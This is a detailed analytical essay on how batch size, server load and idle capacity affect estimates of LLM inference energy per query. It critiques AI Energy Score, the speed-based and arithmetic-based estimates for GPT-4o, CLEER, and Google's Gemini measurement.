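The simulation of a day of 80.2 million queries uses different batch sizes for different models. Small models run on laptops, one query at a time, and a 235-billion-parameter model runs on H200s in batches of 16. Software that routed 80% of queries correctly cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model. Most of the saving comes from using smaller models. A busy service could probably run batches well above 16, which would lower the energy per query in the cloud and make the saving smaller.

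### The objection from underused hardware

Chung and colleagues found that an underused GPU uses more energy per token, and a test with one request leaves the GPU mostly idle. Pronk and Zhao similarly say that existing benchmarks often don't represent realistic production use, so they built theirs on vLLM.

Oviedo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B as their example and take its figure of 1.72 Wh per query from AI Energy Score. The December 2025 AI Energy Score leaderboard lists this figure for the older Llama 3 70B and does not include Llama 3.1 70B. The substitution probably makes little difference, because the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two models scored 17.33 and 17.38. Oviedo and colleagues then divide by 1.7 to convert to FP8, which gives 1.01 Wh.

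| Source | Conditions | Number format | Answer length | Wh per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | One request at a time | FP16 | Probably 10 tokens | 1.72 |
| The same, adjusted | One request at a time | FP8 | Probably 10 tokens | 1.01 |
| Caravaca and colleagues | Production-style serving | FP16 | 300 tokens | 0.08 |
| The same, adjusted | Production-style serving | FP8 | 300 tokens | 0.05 |
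| ML.ENERGY | Production-style serving, four GPUs | BF16 | 361 tokens on average | 0.04 |
| Oviedo and colleagues' estimate | Saturated serving, whole data centre | FP8 | 300 tokens (median) | 0.09 |

The adjusted score is 11 to 25 times the figures of 0.04 to 0.09 Wh, but this comparison has several problems. The first adjustment, a factor of 1.7 for FP8, is doubtful for a single request because FP8 saves energy only in larger batches. With both in FP16, the score is about 21 times Caravaca and colleagues' figure.

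The answer lengths are a bigger problem. If the large models also wrote only ten tokens, 1.72 Wh works out to 619 joules per output token. Yang and Armour measured 33 joules per token for a dense 70-billion-parameter model serving one request at a time on eight H100s. At that rate, ten tokens would take about 0.09 Wh, plus a little for the prompt.

The leaderboard itself suggests a similar figure. Up to 34 billion parameters, energy rises roughly in line with model size, and Yi-1.5-34B used 56 Wh per 1,000 queries. On that trend, Llama 3 70B should have used about 115 Wh, but it used 1,720. The jump occurs where models no longer fit on one GPU, although splitting a model normally adds much less energy than this. Fernandez and colleagues found that four GPUs used 55% more energy than one. The measurements may have included mostly idle GPUs, or the largest models may have written longer answers.

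A later test has the same oddity. For *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025), Hugging Face ran Llama 3.1 70B on a machine with eight A100s and measured 4.91 Wh for a 25-token answer and 9.68 Wh for 100 tokens. Each extra token therefore used about 229 joules. That is seven times Yang and Armour's figure, but the A100 is an older chip.

The 1.72 Wh figure is therefore poor evidence of how much batching saves, because it probably includes some energy unrelated to batch size, and it describes a much shorter answer than the figures beside it. Yang and Armour's 6.6-fold gap is better evidence because the same machine served the same traffic both ways. Oviedo and colleagues are still right that a single-request test can't be scaled up to a service. A 300-token answer served alone would use 2.75 Wh by Yang and Armour's measurement.

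### Whether the scores can rank models

Even if the scores are too high for a busy service, they could still rank models correctly if batching cuts every model's energy by about the same factor. If batching divides one model's energy by 11 and another's by 20, the second can use up to 1.8 times as much energy as the first without batching and still use less with it. The studies differ on how much the factor varies.

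| Study | Factor by which batching cut energy | Models could swap places if their single-request energies differed by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, five model versions | 32 to 47 | 1.5 times |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, batch of 64 | 11 to 20 | 1.8 times |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, one dense model and one mixture-of-experts model | 6.3 and 12.6 | 2 times |
| Yang and Armour, seven configurations on two benchmarks | 2.9 to 18.5 | 6.4 times |

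The last row probably exaggerates the risk for a like-for-like ranking, since it mixes two benchmarks and models with reasoning on and off.

The class A text-generation scores range from 1.31 to 81.82 Wh per 1,000 queries, a factor of 62. Models at opposite ends of that range would almost certainly keep their order on a full server. But 14 models in the middle are within 21% of one another, from Falcon 7B at 15.88 to xLAM 7B at 19.17, and their order is not a reliable guide to which would use less energy in production.

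Single-request scores also distinguish poorly between very small models. SmolLM-135M used 7.28 Wh, and SmolLM-1.7B, with more than twelve times as many parameters, used 7.64 Wh. SmolLM-360M used more than either. This is probably because models this small barely load an H100, so static power and the time the CPU needs to launch each job account for most of the energy. With a full batch, SmolLM-1.7B would have much more arithmetic to do than SmolLM-135M, so the gap between them should widen.

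Some energy rankings are known to reverse with batch size. FP8 uses more energy than BF16 in small batches and usually less in large ones, and Phi-3 Small used less energy per answer than the smaller Phi-3 Mini once batches were large. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that their rankings stayed the same across three serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), which suggests that the rankings don't depend on the choice of software but doesn't address batch size.

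Answer length can also change how models rank on energy use. In Hugging Face's GPT-OSS test, GPT-OSS 120B used less than half as much energy as Phi-4 for 25-token answers (1.84 against 4.03 Wh), but slightly more for 100-token answers (8.31 against 7.93 Wh). A ranking based on ten-token answers might not hold for a chatbot that writes several hundred tokens.

The scores seem very repeatable within one round of tests, as the near-identical results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest. They are less repeatable across rounds. Phi-4 scored 28.74 Wh in February 2025, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a retrained version with the same design, scored 18.42 Wh in December, probably because the test conditions had changed.

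The star ratings are also inconsistent. According to the documentation, the project recalculates them at every update, but on the December leaderboard Phi-4-reasoning-plus has five stars at 18.42 Wh, while gemma-2-2b-it, from the February round, has two stars at 18.64 Wh. Anyone choosing a model should compare the watt-hours instead and ignore small differences.

Hugging Face does not claim that a fixed batch size describes a working service. In its GPT-OSS post, it notes that batching and more compact number formats would improve on its figures, and it announces further work on batching and answer length. Luccioni, who helps lead AI Energy Score, also co-wrote Delavande and colleagues' study and Fernandez and colleagues' paper, which both show that serving conditions strongly affect energy use. *AI Energy Benchmarks*, the software package behind the score's second version, uses PyTorch for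 comparing models and vLLM for testing production deployments.

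## Estimating a closed service from its speed and an assumed batch size

Measuring a model's energy use directly requires a copy of the model, and the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release those models' weights. They also keep private most of the facts needed to estimate it, including the batch size, the chips that serve each model and the number of tokens in a typical query. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another.

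A developer who sends a prompt through a company's API can measure how long the first token takes to arrive and how fast the rest follow. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes such timings for many models. To estimate energy use from these timings, a researcher has to assume what hardware the request ran on and how many other requests shared it.

### From response time to watt-hours

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues applied this method to 30 models. For GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, the calculation has four steps.

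1. Time: they add the wait for the first token to the answer length divided by the speed in tokens per second.
2. Hardware: OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so they put it in their class for the largest models, which occupy a whole server of eight H100 or H200 GPUs with a rated maximum of 10.2 kW.
3. Power: they assume that the GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their maximum and the rest of the server 50%.
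4. Sharing: they divide the power by eight, the assumed batch size, and multiply by a PUE of 1.12 for Microsoft's data centres.

Eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kW, which leaves 4.6 kW for the rest of the server. At the assumed levels the whole server draws about 5.2 kW, so one request's share is about 0.65 kW, or 0.73 kW with the building's overhead. A query with a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer came to 0.42 Wh, or about two seconds at 0.73 kW. The 1.21 Wh result for a 1,000-token answer implies that GPT-4o was delivering roughly 180 tokens per second to each user.

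These figures are estimates for an older model, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI served in March 2025. Jegham and colleagues also used them to estimate that GPT-4o would need 392 to 463 GWh of electricity in 2025, which is more than 35,000 US homes use in a year. That total depends on the assumed batch size as much as the per-query figure does.

### Why the energy nearly halves when the batch doubles

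An appendix to the paper tests other batch sizes for GPT-4o. Going from 4 to 8 cut the energy per query by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cut it by a further 43%.

| Assumed batch size | Assumed GPU power, as a share of the maximum | Energy of the short query |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40–55% | about 0.76 Wh |
| 8 | 45–60% | 0.42 Wh |
| 16 | 55–70% | about 0.24 Wh |

The saving from larger batches in the sensitivity test mostly follows from the formula. On a real server a step takes longer as the batch grows, but Jegham and colleagues keep the time recorded in the speed tests and divide by a larger batch size. Doubling the batch would halve the energy exactly if they had not also raised the assumed GPU power a little. With a batch of 64, the same calculation would give about 0.08 Wh, even with the GPUs at full power. In measured sweeps the saving levels off as the batch grows, but nothing in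 the formula makes it do so.

It makes some sense to hold the speed fixed, since it is the only thing the outsider observed, but not every batch size is compatible with that speed.

The opposite problem appears when the assumed batch size is fixed and the speed varies, as in the comparison of the 30 models. The formula then gives a slower service a higher energy estimate, even though the service may be slow because its batches are large, and large batches save energy. In the toy case of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, a step takes 8.2 milliseconds with 64 requests and 17.8 milliseconds with 256. An outsider who assumed a batch of eight for both servers would conclude that the slower one used about twice as much energy per token, when it actually uses about 40% less.

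Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, and Jegham and colleagues assume the same cloud host and hardware for both. Yet they estimate that a short query uses 1.10 Wh on the first and 0.25 Wh on the second. Speed is the only remaining input that could produce the gap, and the estimates imply about 30 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 and 130 for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 may have run faster because of better software, or because the host put fewer requests on each GPU. Fewer requests per GPU would have raised its energy per token, even though its estimate is lower.

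GPT-4o mini is a smaller and much cheaper model than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's service delivered it more slowly than GPT-4o, and more slowly than Microsoft's cloud delivered it. Jegham and colleagues inferred that OpenAI ran it on older A100 GPUs, and so estimated the same 0.42 Wh as for GPT-4o. They supported the inference with a statistical test, but the test compares energy figures calculated from the speeds, so it can show that the two clouds differ in speed but not why. Epoch AI's 2025 post *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* mentions another possibility, that a provider can serve a model more cheaply by generating its tokens more slowly. If OpenAI had done that by running larger batches, GPT-4o mini would use much less energy than GPT-4o.

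### The throughput that a batch of eight implies

The batch size times the speed each user sees is the throughput of the whole server, so one can check an assumed batch size against the throughput that servers are known to achieve.

The check works best for an open model. For Llama 3.1 405B, Jegham and colleagues estimate 1.99 Wh for the short query, which implies about 30 tokens per second for each user, or 240 for the assumed batch of eight. NVIDIA's benchmarks for the same model on eight H100s, which Oviedo and colleagues used, give 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second under saturated serving. A host running the assumed batch would therefore use 7% to 12% of the server's capacity. Reaching the higher figure at 30 tokens per second each would take about 120 users. That is not an estimate of the real batch, because the benchmark's users may well have received their tokens more slowly, but a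 host competing on price would have good reason to run far more than eight requests at once.

This explains most of the difference between the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.99 Wh from the speed method and 0.39 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues.

The result is different for GPT-4o, where eight users at 180 tokens per second would receive 1,440 tokens per second in total. If GPT-4o were as demanding to run as Llama 3.1 405B, this would be 40% to 70% of the server's benchmark throughput, and at most about 20 requests could share the server at that speed. The assumed batch of eight would then be too small by at most a factor of two or so. If GPT-4o is less demanding, more requests could share the server. Newer chips, more GPUs per model or speculative decoding would also raise the speed each user sees at a given batch size, and an outsider can't tell which of these a provider uses.

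So the same assumption seems badly wrong for one model and roughly plausible for another, because the second service was six times as fast.

### Whether responsive services need small batches

Jegham and colleagues chose a batch size of eight as a midpoint. They argue that providers generally keep batches below 16 so that users don't have to wait. Their evidence is that most services return the first token in less than a second even for long prompts, and that earlier studies measured similar delays at batch sizes of 4 to 16.

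The wait for the first token is weak evidence of batch size, though. Since a new request can join at the next step, its wait depends mainly on the queue and on how long its own prompt takes to process. In the toy case, a step for 256 requests lasts 18 milliseconds, a small part of a delay of several hundred. A first token within a second is equally consistent with a batch of 8 or 200.

Inter-token latency is a better test because each request added to the batch lengthens the step. Chung and colleagues looked for the configuration that used the least energy while keeping the median time between tokens within 50 milliseconds. That limit is equivalent to about 15 words per second, much faster than people read. For Qwen 3 235B A22B Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, the configuration they found had a batch size of 192 on eight H100s and 64 on two B200s. These batch sizes, like the 128 and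 64 already given for the smaller Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking, are at least four times the supposed ceiling of 16.

The defaults of serving software also suggest that responsive services don't need batches below 16. Yang and Armour report that vLLM's default admission limits ranged from 256 to 1,024 requests. A server with full memory will run fewer, but vLLM's developers would be unlikely to choose such high limits if responsive services needed such small batches.

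None of this proves that OpenAI ran GPT-4o in batches of 100. A limit of 50 milliseconds per token allows 20 tokens per second, and GPT-4o delivered about nine times that. On the same hardware, faster service needs smaller batches. In November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform at several levels of load, two of which appear in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

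| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (nine in ten requests are faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 s |

With five requests, each user got close to GPT-4o's 2025 speed, but this seems to be only weak evidence for a small batch. Raising the load about 300-fold, to 1,536 requests, slowed each user only fivefold, so there must be a wide range of loads in between with good speed and many times the throughput. The hardware is also several years newer than the H100. At 1,536 requests the first token took nine seconds, which would be unacceptable in a chat, so an interactive service would stop well short of that load.

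The dispute is therefore more about the speed a provider chooses to offer than about what the hardware allows. A batch below 16 is possible for a service that competes on speed, but it is probably wrong as a general rule for commercial services. The paper's own appendix partly acknowledges this, noting that companies with as much traffic as OpenAI can use larger batches without slowing their users as much as a small service would.

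### Counting the arithmetic

Epoch AI's 2025 post avoids both response times and batch sizes. It starts from the arithmetic an answer requires.

Generating one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion weights per token, a deliberately high estimate. A 500-token answer then takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion operations, or 100 trillion. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 2 bytes per number, so at full speed the answer would need a tenth of a second of one GPU's time.

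Epoch AI assumed that the GPU reaches only 10% of that speed, which raises the tenth of a second to one second. An H100 can draw up to about 1,500 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, and Epoch AI assumed that it draws 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, that is 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

The 10% does the work that the batch size does in the other method, since a fuller batch keeps more of the arithmetic units busy. Epoch AI supported it with prices. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion operations per token. At a rental price of $2 an hour, an H100 running flat out in the FP8 format would produce a million tokens for about 22 cents. Companies that host the model charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit and GPU rental was their main cost, their GPUs were doing about 6% of the arithmetic they could. (The FP8 peak is twice the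 989 trillion used for GPT-4o, so 6% of one is roughly 12% of the other.)

Estimating utilisation from the price is a clever use of public data, because the price has to cover idle GPU hours and partly filled batches. But any profit margin makes the utilisation estimate too low. NVIDIA's higher benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B is about 37% of the 989 trillion. Using 37% instead of 10% in Epoch AI's calculation would give 0.08 Wh. Epoch AI's own alternative assumptions about model size, utilisation and answer length gave estimates from about 0.1 Wh to 4 Wh.

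The 10% corresponds to about 500 tokens per second per GPU, or 4,000 for a server with eight GPUs. If each user received 180 tokens per second, the server would be processing a batch of about 22 requests, almost three times the size Jegham and colleagues assumed.

### Matching closed models to open ones

A third method replaces the assumed batch size with measurements of models that behave like the closed one. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the researchers fit two equations for each model and set-up on local hardware. One predicts response time from the lengths of the prompt and answer, and the other predicts energy. They then find the local set-up whose time equation is closest to that of the closed service and use its energy equation as the estimate. They note that the result depends on the power characteristics of the set-up they select.

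The most ambitious version is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026. The group is a research and advisory company headed by Boris Gamazaychikov, who earlier helped lead AI Energy Score. Its researchers measured the power drawn by more than 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs with different hardware, batching and ways of splitting the model across GPUs. They match each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance and estimate its energy use from those models' power curves. They also calibrate the results against the few figures that providers have disclosed.

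The group estimates Gemini's energy separately because Google runs it on its own TPU chips, whose energy use outsiders have no tool to measure. The group starts from Google's published accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed, the published power of TPUs and assumptions about deployment.

The energy estimates in the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* cover the accelerators, the host server, idle capacity, and cooling and power distribution. They assume the same number of tokens for every model, so a tendency to write long answers doesn't raise a model's estimate. On that basis, the choice of model can change the energy of a task more than thirtyfold. The heavier models in each family, such as Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as the light ones, such as Haiku. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison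 in five, so price was an imperfect guide.

CLEER avoids the main flaw in the speed method. On a metered server, speed, power and batch size change together, so nobody has to hold one fixed while varying another. But two different servers can still look identical from outside. In the toy case, a batch of 100 requests takes 10 milliseconds per step, so each user gets 100 tokens per second. A model 50% larger would need 7.5 milliseconds for the shared part of its step and would reach the same speed with 50 requests. At 600 watts, the first server uses 0.06 joules per token and the second uses 0.12. Price and model quality give only hints about which of the two a closed service resembles.

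Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News he hoped providers who thought the estimates were wrong would "come out and prove it with some actual data". The group says it will replace its estimates with any trustworthy figures that providers publish for individual models.

### Several estimates near 0.3 Wh

The speed method and Epoch AI's arithmetic give estimates for GPT-4o close to the figures already described from Oviedo and colleagues, Altman and Google. All five lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Commentators often compare such figures. Adolf (2026) does so in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* and concludes that an ordinary answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. That may well be the right order of magnitude, but we can infer very little about the batch from the agreement.

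The three outside estimates use different answer lengths, and they are further apart per token than per query.

| Estimate | Energy per query | Answer length | Energy per token | What stands in for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | 300 tokens | 5.0 J | 8 requests |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | 300 tokens (median) | 3.7 J | Throughput of a saturated server |
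| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | 500 tokens | 2.1 J | 10% of peak arithmetic |

The two methods agree on a short chat message but differ on longer answers and prompts. For a 500-token answer, the speed method would give about 0.65 Wh, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI estimated that a 10,000-token prompt would raise the energy of a query from 0.3 Wh to about 2.4 Wh. In Jegham and colleagues' results, going from a 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt with a 1,500-token answer adds 0.57 Wh. Practically all of that increase comes from the 500 extra answer tokens, because their formula counts the prompt only through the wait for the first token.

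Altman's number can't be used to choose between them either, because he didn't give an answer length. With the server power and speed that Jegham and colleagues' results imply, 0.34 Wh fits a batch of about 10 if the average answer has 300 tokens, 15 if it has 500, and 29 if it has 1,000. If ordinary ChatGPT users get slower service than developers, all three batch sizes would be larger.

The figures are also not wholly independent. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI*, a page for teachers and students, cites Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT's energy use. CLEER is calibrated on providers' disclosures, so results close to those disclosures don't independently confirm them. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't show that answering now takes more energy.

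## How full the batches are in practice, and who is charged for idle machines

Every estimate so far depends on how many requests share a GPU. In practice, that number is limited by traffic, because continuous batching can only combine requests that are present at the same time. A model with few users runs in small batches even if its software allows larger ones. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods also use energy, and estimators disagree about whether to count any of that energy toward a query.

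### From arrivals to batch size

By Little's law, the average number of requests in progress equals the average number arriving per second multiplied by the average time each one takes in seconds. On a batched server, that time also depends on the number in progress, because a bigger batch makes each request take longer.

Each step on the toy server used earlier takes 5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds for each request in the batch. If every answer has 300 tokens and prefill takes no time, the server can handle at most about 67 requests per second. The power levels below are again invented.

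| Requests per second | Share of the maximum | Average batch | Time to write an answer | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 s | 1.0 J (at 300 W) |
| 10 | 15% | 18 | 1.8 s | 0.13 J (at 400 W) |
| 33 | 50% | about 100 | 3 s | 0.06 J (at 600 W) |
| 50 | 75% | 300 | 6 s | 0.043 J (at 650 W) |

At half its maximum rate, the server uses about 40% more energy per token than at three-quarters. At 1.5% of the maximum, it uses more than 20 times as much. An ordinary fall in traffic at night therefore raises a popular model's energy use per token fairly little, while a model that gets very few requests can be very inefficient all day.

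### The load experiment on Blackwell GPUs

*Where Does the Energy Go?* measured this effect on a real server with two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, running the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B on vLLM. The study sent the server prompts from ShareGPT conversations at five rates and recorded the power of the GPUs and of the whole machine.

| Requests per second | GPU power | Server power | Tokens per second | Server energy per token |
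|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 W | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 2 | 756 W | 1,265 W | 595 | 2.13 J |
| 4 | 792 W | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 8 | 800 W | 1,354 W | 1,449 | 0.94 J |
| 16 | 802 W | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

GPU power had almost stopped rising by four requests per second. The two CPUs drew about 340 watts at every load, so their energy per token fell from 0.85 to 0.23 joules as the server generated more tokens per second.

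The server was overloaded in the last two rows. At the three lower rates it produced 290 to 400 tokens for each request that arrived, which is a plausible answer length. At 8 and 16 requests per second it produced only 181 and 93, so requests must have been arriving faster than it could answer them. Its limit was probably around five requests per second, and beyond that a higher rate only lengthened the queue.

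Even at the lightest load, one request per second, the server was processing several requests at once. It wrote about 48 tokens per second when it solved mathematics problems one at a time, so it must have had at least eight requests in progress to produce 401. Solving the problems one at a time took 29.8 joules per token, ten times the figure for one request per second and 32 times the figure for sixteen. The 3.2-fold improvement in the table therefore leaves out the tenfold gain that batching had already produced at the lightest load.

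The researchers say the server decoded up to about 20 requests in parallel at the higher loads. This looks too low, because 1,494 tokens per second split among 20 requests is about 75 tokens per second each, more than a request got with the server to itself. A batch of 30 or more fits the figures better. The experiment covers one model on one server, so the exact loads will not carry over to other hardware.

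Benchmarks of saturated serving deliberately exclude lightly loaded periods. Yang and Armour, for example, discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the batch was filling or emptying. Their figures are accurate for a full server, but a commercial service also has to run through quiet periods.

### The claimed hundredfold saving from timing

Delavande and colleagues tested whether the timing of requests can make batches more efficient. They sent 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B on Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server, with either random delays or fixed gaps of 50, 300 or 500 milliseconds, and calculated the average energy per request. They compared this with the Transformers library handling one request at a time.

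| Set-up | Energy per request | In joules |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers library, one request at a time | 0.12 Wh | 432 J |
| Text Generation Inference, continuous batching | 0.0096 Wh | 35 J |
| Text Generation Inference, one request every 500 ms | 0.0011 Wh | 4 J |

From the first and last rows they conclude that the timing of requests can cut energy by a factor of up to 100.

The first step, a factor of 12.5, is believable but has several causes. The server software combines requests, and it also fuses many small GPU jobs into fewer large ones, which would save energy even without batching. The number format may have changed as well. The paper lists the baseline in one place as BF16, the same 2-byte format as the server, and in another as float32, which takes 4 bytes. In the paper's tests, switching from float32 to shorter formats cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four in the larger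 models but made little difference in decode. If the baseline used float32, some of the 12.5-fold saving comes from the change in format.

The second step, from 35 joules to 4, is much harder to accept. At one request every half second, 10,000 requests take 83 minutes. At 0.0011 Wh (4 joules) each, they would use 11 Wh in all. An idle H100 draws around 120 watts, so it would use about 167 Wh in 83 minutes, fifteen times as much.

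The figure is too low even if it excludes idle time. If the prompts averaged about 1,200 tokens, as elsewhere in the study, prefill alone needs about 19 trillion operations. An H100 running at its peak speed for that format would take 19 milliseconds to do them, which at 500 watts uses nearly 10 joules before the model generates a second token. The most likely explanation is an error in how the test assigned energy to requests, such as a measuring window that closed too early.

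It is also unclear why wide spacing should help. Delavande and colleagues argue that regular gaps produce a steady stream of aligned requests, which keeps the GPU busy and the batch larger. But requests can join a continuous batch at any step, so they don't need to be aligned. Wider gaps also mean fewer requests in progress, by Little's law. With 300-token answers, the toy server would average about 43 requests at a gap of 50 milliseconds and three at 500.

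They repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s and measured as little as 0.024 Wh per request, which they note is less than the 8-billion-parameter model consumed when run with the Transformers library. That comparison again mixes the effects of software and batching, and it has no single-request baseline for the larger model.

The experiment supports a large saving from moving to a modern serving engine under load, but not a further ninefold saving from spacing requests evenly. To fill a batch, an operator has to bring requests closer together, which usually means making some users wait.

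### Peaks, spare machines and work that can wait

Outside the busiest hours, a chat service has more machines than it needs. The operator can spread the traffic over all of them in small batches, or concentrate it on some and leave the rest idle. Concentrating it usually saves energy, because a lightly loaded server draws nearly as much power as a full one, while an idle server draws much less.

An operator can also give spare machines other work. Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google technologists, describe in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* how the company moves models between chips in near real time as demand changes, so that fewer chips sit idle assigned to a model nobody is using.

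The other way to fill the gaps is to sell them for work that isn't urgent. Providers call this batch processing, but here a "batch" is a file of requests that a customer submits together, which the provider can run in whatever steps have room. OpenAI charges half its normal price for such work, finishes it within 24 hours and lets customers submit far more of it than its ordinary limits allow. It suggests using the service to run evaluations, classify large datasets or process document collections for search.

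Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes the same 50% discount and reports that most jobs finish in less than an hour. A single submission can hold up to 100,000 requests, and any not processed within 24 hours expire, so Anthropic can let this work lapse if capacity never becomes free. The short completion times suggest that capacity usually does become free, at many hours of the day and not only at night. This evidence is indirect, since Anthropic could also be reserving machines for these jobs.

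The 50% discount for delayed work reflects what customers will accept in return for waiting and what it costs the provider to use hardware it has already bought, so it does not measure the energy saved. Delayed work probably does run in larger batches than chat, because nobody is watching the tokens arrive and the provider can ignore inter-token latency.

Work that can wait could also help the electricity grid. Ostrovsky (2026), in the Epoch AI overview *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that data centres could partly shut down at times of peak demand. If they gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption this way, the American grid could recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity. Ostrovsky adds that significant technical obstacles remain and that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

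### What Google's measurement shows about batches

Google is in a position to see all of this from the inside, and its 2025 study of the Gemini assistant is the best public evidence from a working service. Elsworth and colleagues metered the machines that served each model, including the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts, and recorded how many of their assigned hours the machines were idle. They calculated

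total energy = average power × assigned time × PUE

idle energy = idle power × idle time

and added these up over all machines and hours. They counted whatever was left after idle energy and building overhead as active energy. Of the 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh and idle machines 0.02 Wh.

Idle machines account for about 10% of the energy but a larger share of machine time, because an idle machine draws less power than a busy one. The server figures of Oviedo and colleagues suggest that it draws between a quarter and two-fifths as much. At that rate, 10% of the energy corresponds to a quarter to a third of the machine's time. This is only a rough guide, because Google's chips may behave differently.

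The 10% also doesn't measure how full the batches are. These formulas count a machine running a single request as active, so the energy it wastes on unused capacity is included in the 0.14 Wh for accelerators. If Google spread its night traffic over every machine, the idle share would fall but total energy use would rise.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that accelerators used 0.10 Wh per prompt in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, a group they chose to imitate a highly utilised benchmark. The fleet as a whole used 1.4 times as much. If the difference came entirely from utilisation, Google's average batch would be reasonably efficient, since serving requests one at a time uses several times as much energy per token. But the most efficient data centres might also have newer chips, or serve more prompts with small models.

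Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 over the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines. A smaller model lets Google run larger batches within the same latency limit, so some of the gain from batching is probably counted under models.

#### What the median leaves out

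Google divides a model's idle energy equally among that model's prompts, so a prompt to a rarely used model can be assigned much more of it than a prompt to a model that receives millions. Elsworth and colleagues note that a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, partly because they go to models with low utilisation or have many tokens. They therefore publish a median, which extreme values barely affect.

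The median describes a typical prompt fairly well, but it leaves out the prompts with the emptiest batches. Suppose nine prompts in ten go to a busy model and use 0.2 Wh each, while one in ten goes to a little-used model and uses 2 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh but the average is 0.38 Wh, so the total energy use is almost twice what the median would suggest. Google has not published its average.

The sum also includes only machines assigned to a model, so it would exclude any that Google has switched on but not yet assigned.

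Vahdat and Dean stress that real utilisation can be much lower than the theoretical maximum, and they call the chip-only figure of 0.10 Wh "an optimistic scenario at best". They state that no independent third party has verified the data. Google had an interest in reporting a low number, but its main published result is the wider figure, which covers more than the chips.

#### Newer disclosures

No provider seems to have published a newer measurement of this kind. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. Mukherjee's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (November 2026) still discusses the water figure from the 2025 study.

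Other companies have disclosed less than Google, whose disclosure is the only one that separates idle machines from busy ones. Microsoft gives only the range from a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues that assumes full batches. The French company Mistral published emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token response, but not the energy per query.

### Three ways to charge the idle machines

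Suppose a fleet of 100 servers is fully busy for 12 hours a day, and for the other 12 hours half stay fully busy and half sit idle. A busy server draws 7 kW and answers 20,000 queries an hour, so each query uses 0.35 Wh on the server that answers it. An idle server draws 2.7 kW, so the idle servers add 1,620 kWh a day, bringing the total to 14,220 kWh for 36 million queries.

| Who pays for the idle servers | Busy-hour query | Quiet-hour query |
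|---|---|---|
| All queries equally | 0.40 Wh | 0.40 Wh |
| Queries sent while the servers idle | 0.35 Wh | 0.49 Wh |
| Queries sent at the peak, which required the servers | 0.42 Wh | 0.35 Wh |
| No query; the operator's decision to build | 0.35 Wh | 0.35 Wh |

The first three rules each account for the full 14,220 kWh, but they differ in which queries get the largest shares. Assigning idle energy to queries in quiet hours makes some sense to an engineer reading a meter at night, but a planner has more reason to assign it to queries at the peak, since the company bought the extra 50 servers for the busy hours. Google's method is close to the first rule, applied to each model separately.

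#### The average query

Sharing idle energy among all queries is the right method for anyone who needs a total. A company that reports its emissions, or a researcher who multiplies energy per query by the number of queries, has to include the standby machines. This average also allows a fair comparison of two services, even if one keeps far more machines on standby than the other. The Sustainable AI Group includes idle capacity in its estimates for closed models because it designed them partly for corporate emissions inventories.

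Google's 0.24 Wh per query includes idle capacity, which Oviedo and colleagues' 0.31 Wh leaves out. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh per chatbot message goes further by including energy used to develop the model.

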